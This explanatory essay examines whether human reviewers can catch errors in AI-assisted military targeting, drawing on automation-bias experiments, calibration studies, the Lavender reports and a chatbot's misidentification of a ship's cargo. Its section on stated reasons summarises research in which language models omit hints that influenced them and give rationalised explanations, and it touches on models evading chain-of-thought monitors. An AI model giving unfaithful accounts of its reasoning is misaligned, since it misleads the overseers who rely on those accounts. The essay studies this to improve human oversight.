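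According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which retells the CNN report, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence from the Pacific command in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

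The military prepared to intercept the ship. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two sources told CNN that armed personnel were planning to board it, and two others said that aircraft were already in the air. A closer look at the report revealed the mistake only after these preparations were under way. One source said that the incident "almost started a war", which is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

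The report's format was probably a large part of why readers trusted it. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. The format normally implies that an analyst has weighed the sources, but AI produced this report without weighing them. One line stating that a chatbot had identified the cargo and that nobody had checked its answer against the manifest would have given readers a reason to hesitate.

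The published accounts don't establish that tracing the report to its origin stopped the operation. Ynet reports that officials decided to scrutinise the report and then discovered that AI had helped to produce it. The Jerusalem Post says an analyst at Special Operations Command found out about the AI. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that CNN's report does not explain how the error came to light. Somebody may have found it by tracing the report back to the chatbot, or by rereading the manifest or telephoning Hawaii, and learned about the chatbot only later.

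Keating considers the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That seems right for the analyst, who apparently accepted the chatbot's answer. The label fits the officers planning the boarding less well, because if the report did not mention AI, they were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. AI, she said, makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

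### Confidence scores

The screen shows a confidence of 87 percent for the clinic. The reviewer first needs to establish what that number refers to. It might be the probability that the building is a command post today, or only the probability that the objects in its yard are vehicles. In the second case, the score could be accurate and have almost no bearing on whether to bomb the building.

Suppose the score does refer to whether the building is a command post. A score is well calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of 100 buildings scored at 87 percent, about 87 would be command posts. Good calibration is useful, but it describes the group as a whole and can hide large differences in accuracy within it.

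| Age of entry | Buildings scored 87% | Really command posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Old | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All | 100 | 87 | 87% |

In this invented example the system is perfectly calibrated, but nearly half of the buildings with old entries are something else. A reviewer who saw only the score would treat all 100 buildings alike. She also needs the date of each entry, unless the developers have already built it into the score.

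Calibration also depends on conditions staying similar to those in which developers tested the system. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers and other models on distorted data and found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased. War can change the data in much the same way, as armies move their headquarters, civilians flee and smoke covers towns. The system's confidence scores may still look normal.

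Language models can also state their confidence in words or figures. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested several models and found them overconfident on the whole. Most of the confidence levels they stated fell between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five, much as people tend to answer. Those models are old now, and newer ones may do better, but the result is a reason to ask for a system's record of right and wrong answers before relying on its percentages.

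A low score can still be useful because it directs the analyst to cases that are ambiguous to the model. Stale data is a different problem because it can be unambiguous. The entry for the clinic clearly identifies a command post and, if the Times's sources are right, the coding for the school clearly labelled it a military target.

### Why the stated reasons may not be the real ones

Researchers call a language model's written reasons faithful if they describe what actually produced the answer. A model generates its explanation the same way as its other text, by producing words that fit the context, and this process does not guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

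For example, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in school, which is valid but was not the method the model had used.

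In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often models leave out something that influenced them. They asked two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one added to the prompt. Hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had very probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

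Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Explanations that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader could not have used length or detail as a sign of honesty. The models also mentioned hints less often when questions were harder.

That study did not involve choosing targets, but the same thing could happen with the clinic. The old database label, "command post", could work like one of the study's hints. The model might adopt it at once, then write three paragraphs about the vehicles and the radio traffic and mention the database entry only briefly or not at all. The analyst would check the vehicles and the radio traffic, find both consistent with a headquarters, and never check the database entry, which was wrong.

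Hints planted by researchers may exaggerate the problem. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without such hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both or no to both and gave a sensible-looking argument for each answer, so at least one of the arguments had to be a rationalisation. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful in 13 percent of pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro in only 0.14 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, in 0.04 percent.

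The same Claude model therefore looks very unreliable on one test and almost perfect on the other, because the tests measure different things. A model that always followed the database label would never contradict itself, so checking for contradictory answers would not reveal that it had relied on stale data. The hint experiment is probably the closer comparison for that case.

Reviewers have more reason to trust a model's written reasoning when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that the text is then part of the computation, so the model has difficulty hiding what it is doing. Working out whether three convoys could reach a bridge before dark might be such a problem, but a model can repeat a label from a database without writing out any reasoning.

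A trace can be completely faithful even when the recommendation is mistaken. "I classified this building as military because the official database does" might accurately describe how the system reached its recommendation, even if the database is wrong. The trace would direct the reviewer to the relevant record, but she would still have to find out whether the record was true.

### Citations

A reviewer can check a cited source without knowing how the model reached its answer. She needs to find out whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is correct. Models have cited sources that don't exist or don't support the claim, and a citation can't show whether the source itself is correct.

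In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a study for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) tested eight AI search tools. They gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked it to identify the article, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37 percent, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94 percent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but indicated doubt in only 15 of its answers.

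A military system that searches a fixed set of classified databases should invent fewer sources than a tool that searches the open web, but it could still cite a real document that doesn't support the claim. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) checked whether the sources cited by several models supported their answers to medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30 percent of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

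Both studies tested products from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates for current systems may well be lower. The type of error matters more here than the exact rate, because a citation to a genuine report that doesn't contain the claim is hard to spot. The reviewer has to read the report to discover the error, whereas a dead link is obvious as soon as somebody clicks on it.

A good citation might have helped a great deal in the case of the ship. If the report had linked the claim about nuclear components to a particular line of the manifest, any reader with access could have compared the two. In Minab, however, a citation would have led to the DIA's entry, which by most accounts supported the recommendation.

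### Reasons that someone can check

Suppose the trace for the clinic includes the statement "vehicle activity is consistent with a headquarters". The analyst can't do much with it, because vehicles also come and go at clinics and bakeries, and hardly any photograph of the yard would prove the statement false.

A claim such as "the image of 3 March shows four army trucks at the north gate" is useful because it could easily be false and the analyst can check it. She can open the image, count the trucks and see whether they are actually ambulances. She can do this whether or not the model really relied on the trucks, because the claim is about what was at the gate. If they turn out to be ambulances, she has grounds to reject or delay the recommendation.

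Checkable claims can still mislead because the model selects them. It could list five true facts about the trucks and the radio masts but leave out the red crescent on the roof. The analyst would confirm all five and feel reassured. A better trace would also state what should be visible if the recommendation were wrong, such as a separate public entrance or patients waiting outside, and whether anyone had looked for it.

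The check also has to go beyond the records that produced the recommendation. The target database would only have confirmed the Minab recommendation, but a recent satellite image would have shown the playground and the separate entrances, and a web search might have found the school's site. Either finding would have conflicted with the official entry and justified asking for a delay while somebody found out which was right. The conflict alone wouldn't have proved the entry wrong, because a building with a playground can still have a military use and online maps contain mistakes.

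## Whether reviewers look at the trace

The analyst can find out with one click that nobody has verified the clinic's entry for six years. But she may never click, because she has sixty targets to review, the system was right about every building she checked last week, and the commander is waiting for the list.

### What a check costs and what it returns

Researchers have two main explanations for why people stop checking. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call them the cognitive-heuristic account and the overtrust account. According to the first, people save effort by accepting a decision aid's answer instead of searching for themselves. According to the second, they believe the aid is better than it is. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) explain in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* how the two can reinforce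 each other. Each correct answer raises a person's trust, so she checks a little less. Because the aid is usually right, nothing bad follows, and she concludes that checking less is safe.

Skipping a check can be perfectly sensible. In a simple cost-benefit model, a check is worth making if

p × s × L > c

where p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong, s is the probability that a check would stop the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of the check. (The model ignores good targets that she might reject by mistake after checking.)

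Suppose a check takes the analyst ten minutes and stops 70 percent of the errors she checks. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, she spends 10 / (0.1 × 0.7), or about 143 minutes, for every error she stops. If the software improves and only one in a hundred is wrong, she spends about 24 hours per error stopped. Bombing a clinic is far worse than losing a day, or even a month, of an analyst's work, so by this rule she should check everything.

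The reviewer's own experience will suggest that checking the trace isn't worth the time. Thirty checks take five hours, and if one recommendation in a hundred has an error, there is an 81 percent chance that those checks stop none. Every check takes time from her shift, but few of them help anyone, and those who benefit are mostly people she will never meet. If she skips the checks and misses an error, she may never hear about it.

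A reviewer may also go along with the software to protect her career. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, writes for the Modern War Institute at West Point that commanders who follow their own judgment and get it wrong may look negligent, while those who followed the AI can say they used the most advanced tool available.

Each check also takes ten minutes that the analyst could spend on other work, so checking all sixty targets would take her ten hours. If half of the wrong recommendations but only a tenth of the right ones rest on old database entries, as before, about eight of the sixty targets have old entries, including three of the six errors. Checking those eight takes less than an hour and a half and stops about two errors, while checking the other 52 takes nearly nine hours and stops about two more. An analyst who leaves most traces unopened may therefore be using her time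 well, as long as she knows which ones to open.

In some jobs the correct procedure is to leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches them from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, though the manual also tells them to monitor the launch closely. Everyone on deck sees at once whether a launch has worked. But a headquarters that seldom learns what its targets really were can't estimate p, so it can't tell whether its analyst is saving effort or missing errors.

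### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on this question in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator for eight trials of just over eight minutes each. They had to keep a marker lined up with a moving target while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

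Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map on the same screen were always accurate. The students could therefore check the aid with a glance, although the moving target needed constant attention.

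The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, while those without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, so they caught about 35 percent of them. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it was wrong or silent. The aid is worth using if every event matters equally, but not if the errors it introduces are much more serious than those it prevents.

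On average, the students underrated the aid but still followed most of its mistakes, so overtrust alone doesn't explain the results. They thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Trust did matter somewhat, because students who thought wrong instructions were more common followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). But the feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task was a stronger predictor of following wrong instructions (r = 0.66).

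In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether having another person present would help people catch errors. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs, with the co-pilot sharing responsibility for monitoring while also doing multiplication problems. On average, participants followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction or telling people in training that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of automation error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions participants followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but not the number of unannounced events they missed.

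The participants in both experiments were students earning course credit, and pressing the wrong button had no consequences for anyone. Professional pilots have much better reasons to check, but NASA's flight-deck studies suggest that these reasons aren't enough to protect them.

The earliest of these studies, *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), compared kinds of checklist in a flight simulation. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 percent of pilots shut down an engine that was not on fire when an automated checklist wrongly advised it, compared with 25 percent of those using a traditional checklist. Hay adds that crews with the automated cues talked less among themselves before they decided. That matters for the headquarters, where the lawyer and the commander might learn of the analyst's doubts only if the three of them talk.

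In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, which display flight information on computer screens. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots were more likely to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that in the NASA research, almost all pilots who got a false fire warning shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of a fire they could check.

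The false fire warning is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a pilot may reasonably act on a doubtful warning. Ignoring a real engine fire could kill everyone on board, while an airliner can usually fly on with one engine shut down. The risks at the headquarters are closer to the reverse, because a delayed strike can often go ahead later, but bombing a clinic can't be undone. However, an officer who believes that a missile is about to leave the building may see the choice much as the pilots did.

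Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed this research and concluded that complacency and automation bias are largely problems of attention. Complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated process, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Jovchevski and colleagues report that the review also found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. The clinic's label, "probable command post", falls between these, but the clinic's place on a ranked list of targets is close to a recommendation to strike.

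### When the check is hard

Divided attention does not seem to be the only cause of automation bias, so the headquarters may not prevent it by giving the analyst nothing else to do. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found that people also showed the bias when they had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. They suggest that mental load matters, whether it comes from several tasks at once or from one difficult check. The evidence was patchy because few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group.

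Manzey and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty directly. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid gave 42 of the students a diagnosis, and the other 14 worked without the aid. Each raw reading was hidden until a student clicked on it, then stayed visible for ten seconds. The software logged every click, so the researchers knew which evidence each student had opened before accepting a diagnosis.

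For the simplest faults, which took two readings to verify, the students opened 97.6 percent of what they needed. This fell to 93.1 percent for faults that took three or four readings, and to 91.1 percent for those that also required them to adjust the system and watch the result. The students checked less as checking got harder, but the drop was small. They had passed a test on the system, received €70 and been explicitly warned to verify every diagnosis, so an analyst at the end of a night shift might well skip more.

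Over time, they also opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful, but kept opening those they needed to verify a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues interpret this as learning to check efficiently. An analyst who opens only the traces with old entries would be doing much the same.

Medical experiments have had mixed results. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) tested software that warns about unsafe prescriptions. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect warnings. The researchers expected task complexity and interruptions to make a difference, but neither did. Lyell, Coiera and Magrabi later found that people checked prescriptions less when they had decision support. When the support was wrong, less checking was associated with more prescribing errors.

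Outside medicine, *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on AI that preselects job applicants, also found that decisions depended on how intensively people checked the software's output. Hay cites a more recent study in which people who relied heavily on AI spent less time evaluating its explanations. None of this proves that the same people would have decided better if they had checked more, since careful people may both check more and decide better.

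### Opening the data without taking it in

The life-support experiment was designed so that the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, after 18 correct ones in a row. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43 percent) accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Most of the 18 were still checking the aid. According to the log, eleven had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The readings unambiguously contradicted the diagnosis, and the students knew how to interpret them.

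The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it kept to their usual speed. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had kept checking the readings without paying attention to what they saw.

To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asked what the student had just looked at. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened everything they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the reading had been much lower. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

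These numbers are very small, but they matter for measuring P(look) from an activity log. In the catch-rate formula, looking means examining the grounds for a recommendation. If the headquarters had counted every opened trace as a look, it would have classed most of the 18 students as careful reviewers and concluded that the trace was at fault. The time they spent reading each trace would have been a better measure.

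Jovchevski and colleagues draw a moral distinction between two kinds of automation bias. In the "weak" kind, a person follows the aid without consulting readily available evidence, which they regard as something like negligence. In the "strong" kind, the person knows of contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway. The four students who couldn't recall the readings don't fit neatly into either category, because they had consulted the evidence and still didn't know what it showed.

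The second experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail makes people more careful. Half of the students saw it fail once at the start of the session. Two of these 44 accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the other 44. The early failure also lowered their trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They kept checking at a high level even after their trust had recovered.

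Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after twenty. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people get steadily more careless with each correct answer. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects normally develop over months or years, while their sessions lasted a few hours. An analyst who has used the same software for a year may behave quite differently.

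### How many minutes there are for each target

All of these people had enough time to check. The United States struck some 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, according to Marijan in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*. The Maven Smart System supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, as Hudson (2026) notes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, citing Reuters. Hudson also cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude turned planning that once took weeks into real-time operations.

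Suppose 20 people review 1,000 targets in a day, each working a 12-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target if they do nothing else. If every target needs approval from an analyst, a lawyer and a commander, each of them has an average of 4.8 minutes per target. If meals, briefings and handovers take up a quarter of each shift, that falls to 3.6 minutes.

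In 3.6 minutes the analyst can easily open a trace and read the date of a database entry, but she probably can't get a recent satellite image, compare it with the old one and call somebody who knows the town. If that kind of check takes one person half an hour, there are too many targets for each to get one.

| Targets in a day | Minutes per target | Share that could get a 30-minute check |
|---|---|---|
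| 250 | 57.6 | 100% |
| 500 | 28.8 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 48% |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 24% |

At 1,000 targets, P(look) for this kind of check can't exceed 48 percent, however conscientious the reviewers are. Using the earlier figures of 70 percent for seeing the error and 85 percent for acting in time, reviewers catch at most 29 percent of the errors, unless they can tell in advance which targets are doubtful. With twice the staff, they could check almost all 1,000 targets. If the number of targets doubled instead, the maximum catch rate would halve.

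However, a thousand strikes in a day may not have required a thousand decisions that day, because American lists of Iranian targets went back decades. If the same 20 people had worked on the list for eight hours a day over 100 days before the war, they would have had 16 hours for each target. The pace of the first day is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone had examined a fixed site such as a bridge or a barracks.

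The extra time helps only if somebody uses it, and a check made months earlier may be out of date by the day of the strike. The school in Minab had been visibly separate from the naval base for about ten years, so a lack of time on the first morning can't fully explain that strike. The daily arithmetic applies much better to targets that nobody could have checked in advance because they appeared during the war, such as a mobile missile launcher or a building where a commander has just arrived.

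Marijan worries that at such speeds human judgment becomes "procedural rather than genuinely reflective". Witnesses similarly told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In the worst case Hudson describes, a reviewer sees only the final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide.

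### Lavender

The best-known report of reviews that lasted only seconds comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. The officers said reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

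The army denied this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently, which is hard to reconcile with a 20-second review.

Both accounts could be partly true. An analyst might have studied the evidence about a man for an hour before another officer spent 20 seconds approving the strike. Or the rules might have required an independent examination that few people carried out. To find out, an investigator would need to know what happened before the 20 seconds began, which the approval time alone can't show.

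If the officers' account is right, the check was nearly useless for catching the errors that mattered most. Confirming that a target is a man can reveal that the system marked a woman by mistake, but it can't distinguish a militant from a male civilian with the same name. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list would be marked by mistake, and most of the men among them would stay on it even if every reviewer followed the procedure exactly.

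Some commentators have called Lavender a case of automation bias, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the reviewers did not have a reasonable amount of time to verify the targets, or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use of the system and not from the reviewers' bias. That seems right, and it affects what an army would have to change, because training can help a reviewer who has time to check and doesn't, but can do very little for one who has 20 seconds.

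At that speed, one person can approve 1,000 names in about five and a half hours. Giving each name the 14.4 minutes from the calculation above would take 240 hours, and a reviewer cannot add those hours to the schedule.

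## Whether explanations help people spot a wrong recommendation

Suppose the analyst opens the trace for the clinic and has 15 minutes to read the system's reasons for labelling the building a command post. If those reasons help her notice that the label is wrong, they raise the middle factor in the catch-rate formula, which is the chance that a reviewer who looks sees the error.

Some experiments can't show whether explanations help people spot a wrong recommendation, because nobody in them received one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, reports gains from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice. Anyone who agreed with all of it would have got every case right, so an explanation that only made people more likely to agree would still have raised accuracy. A useful experiment mixes right and wrong recommendations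 and compares people who get an explanation with people who don't. Ideally, it also reports how often people catch the wrong recommendations, separately from overall accuracy.

### Doctors with a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in medicine, published in the journal JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the study. The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read short accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

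Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the predictions came from a biased model, which relied on irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. About half of the clinicians also saw images that highlighted what the model had relied on.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. The table shows how the predictions changed that figure, in percentage points.

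| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations restored about two of the eleven percentage points of accuracy lost to the biased model. The 95 percent confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the explanations may not have helped at all, or they may have reversed more than half of the loss. Each case involved three possible diagnoses, so these figures measure overall accuracy, not the catch rate.

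The images did contain a clue to the bias. In the University of Michigan's account, Jabbour says the problem is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A highlight on an X-ray shows which area affected the model's prediction, but not what the model inferred from it. To recognise the bias, a clinician would have to ask why bone density had affected a prediction about the lungs. They would then have to decide how much of the prediction to discard.

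Specialists are vulnerable to wrong advice too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong AI recommendations for mammograms. According to Jovchevski and colleagues' summary, radiologists at every level of experience became less accurate, and the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI. The study didn't test whether explanations help, but it gives some idea of the influence they would have to overcome.

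*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and finally with an added map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the prediction and to 88.5 percent with the map. The gain after the map was added could be due to chance or to seeing the same scan again. The averages also don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the surgeons caught.

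### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld (2023) theorize in *In Search of Verifiability* that such results are so often disappointing because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

Their main example is a maze. A person may have to try every passage to find out whether there is a way through. If an AI answers yes and draws the path, she can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Without the drawing, she can only trust the AI, ignore it or solve the maze herself.

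Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in mathematics, whose solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, can be very slow to find. One example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. A network of 50 points has 3⁵⁰ possible colourings, or about 7 × 10²³, but if it has 100 connections, anyone can check a proposed colouring with 100 comparisons.

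Even in the maze example, a drawn path can confirm that a way through exists, but it can't show that the AI's answer is wrong. If the path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through. If the AI wrongly says there is no way through, it has no path to draw.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question the person has to answer. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI says which one is nearest and draws the path to it. They expect this to help very little, because the person still has to find the shortest paths to the other two exits before she can compare them. They think drawing all three paths would help. These are conjectures, but they fit the clinic's case quite well. A list of reasons for choosing this building likewise leaves the analyst to work out for herself what else the building could be.

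Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested explanations on mazes. According to Fok and Weld, highlighted paths made the AI's answers easier to check, and people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Fok and Weld suggest that highlighting 90 percent of the path might be enough, so an explanation may help even if checking still takes some effort.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) got a much less encouraging result with two other tasks, judging whether a review was positive or negative and answering logical reasoning questions. The explanations, which highlighted influential words or gave a written rationale, made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. They were no more useful than showing the AI's confidence.

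This could happen with a film review. Suppose a critic praises the photography and music for two paragraphs and then says that she walked out before the end. An AI that calls the review positive can highlight the praise. The explanation looks convincing because every highlighted phrase is in the text and is positive, and only someone who reads the rest will notice the mistake. Highlighting works much better for a question such as where Albert Einstein was born. If the highlighted sentence comes from a trustworthy encyclopedia and names the town, the reader doesn't need to read anything else to check the answer.

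The encyclopedia has to be trustworthy, though. In Minab, a sentence from the official target database would only have confirmed the mistake.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier studies by whether the explanation helped people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five tests where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 tests the explanation did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not outperform both. The remaining three, including the two by Bansal and colleagues, looked like successes, but people did equally well with just the recommendation and a confidence score.

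The five successes include studies that used trivia questions or questions about Wikipedia articles, and two in which people could question the AI about its answers. They are probably the closest of the 29 to the situation of an intelligence officer who asks a chatbot about a ship's manifest and gets a passage from the manifest in reply.

The split is almost suspiciously neat, and Fok and Weld already knew the results of the experiments when they judged which explanations allowed verification. For example, they classified a written rationale for questions about long documents as not allowing verification, but an interactive rationale for a similar task as allowing it. That may well be right, since a person can ask an interactive system for the missing passage. But a fairer test would be to classify the explanations before running the experiments.

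### Drone missions

Experiments on drone operation are more useful for measuring catch rates because many report separately how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. Researchers in this field call a system transparent if its display helps the operator understand what the system is doing and why. Designers often use the three-level Situation Awareness Agent-based Transparency (SAT) model. Level 1 covers the system's goals and intentions, level 2 its reasons, and level 3 the outcome it projects if the operator follows its advice.

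In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, using displays designed in consultation with the Australian defence organisation. They had 25 seconds per mission to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, based on travel time, fuel use, how easy each vehicle would be to detect, and conditions along the route such as rain. An automated aid recommended one of the vehicles, but in a quarter of the missions it was wrong because it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect.

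Suppose travel time counts for 80 percent of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 25, but rain on vehicle 1's route adds 15. If the aid doesn't account for the rain, it recommends vehicle 1, which would actually take 35 minutes.

The simpler display showed how much weight the aid gave to each factor. The detailed display, which broadly covered all three SAT levels, added the aid's scores for both vehicles and a symbol for every condition it had taken into account. A student who saw rain on the map but no rain symbol on the graph could tell that the aid had not accounted for it. Every student completed 100 missions with each display.

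The first two columns of figures below come from the 64 students who saw no confidence ratings. The last column is a calculation.

| | Simpler display | Detailed display | Detailed display, if students had rejected as many good recommendations as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catch rate** | 72% | 73% | 82% |
| **False rejection rate** | 15% | 9% | 15% |
| **Average time for a correct decision** | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | – |

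If 250 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, students with the detailed display would reject 45 fewer good ones and catch two or three more errors. The first difference is well beyond chance, but the second is not. The students also decided faster, found the work less demanding and trusted the aid more.

The detailed display made the students better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their sensitivity, calculated from the average rates in the table, rose from about 1.6 to 1.95. If they had kept rejecting 15 percent of the good recommendations, they would have caught more of the bad ones, about 82 percent according to the standard model. But they also became more willing to agree with the aid, so almost all of the improvement was in accepting good recommendations.

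That was a reasonable way to earn the performance bonus, because the aid was right three times out of four and missing an error apparently counted against a student no more than rejecting a good recommendation. A headquarters would want its reviewers to use the extra discernment differently, because an error missed there can mean bombing a clinic.

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, found a similar pattern with 193 participants who had a minute for each decision. The aid was reliable in 65 percent of missions for some participants and 90 percent for others. With a more detailed display, correct acceptance rose from 88 to 94 percent, even though participants also had to say correctly whether the aid's information was accurate. The average time for a correct decision fell from 18 seconds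 to 13.5.

The catch rate did not improve. Among participants with the more reliable aid, it was 67 percent with less detail and 65 percent with more. Those with the detailed display caught 76 percent of errors if their aid was often unreliable but only 65 percent if it was usually reliable, which fits the research on rare errors. (The figures for the reliable aid are rough, because each participant saw at most a dozen wrong recommendations.)

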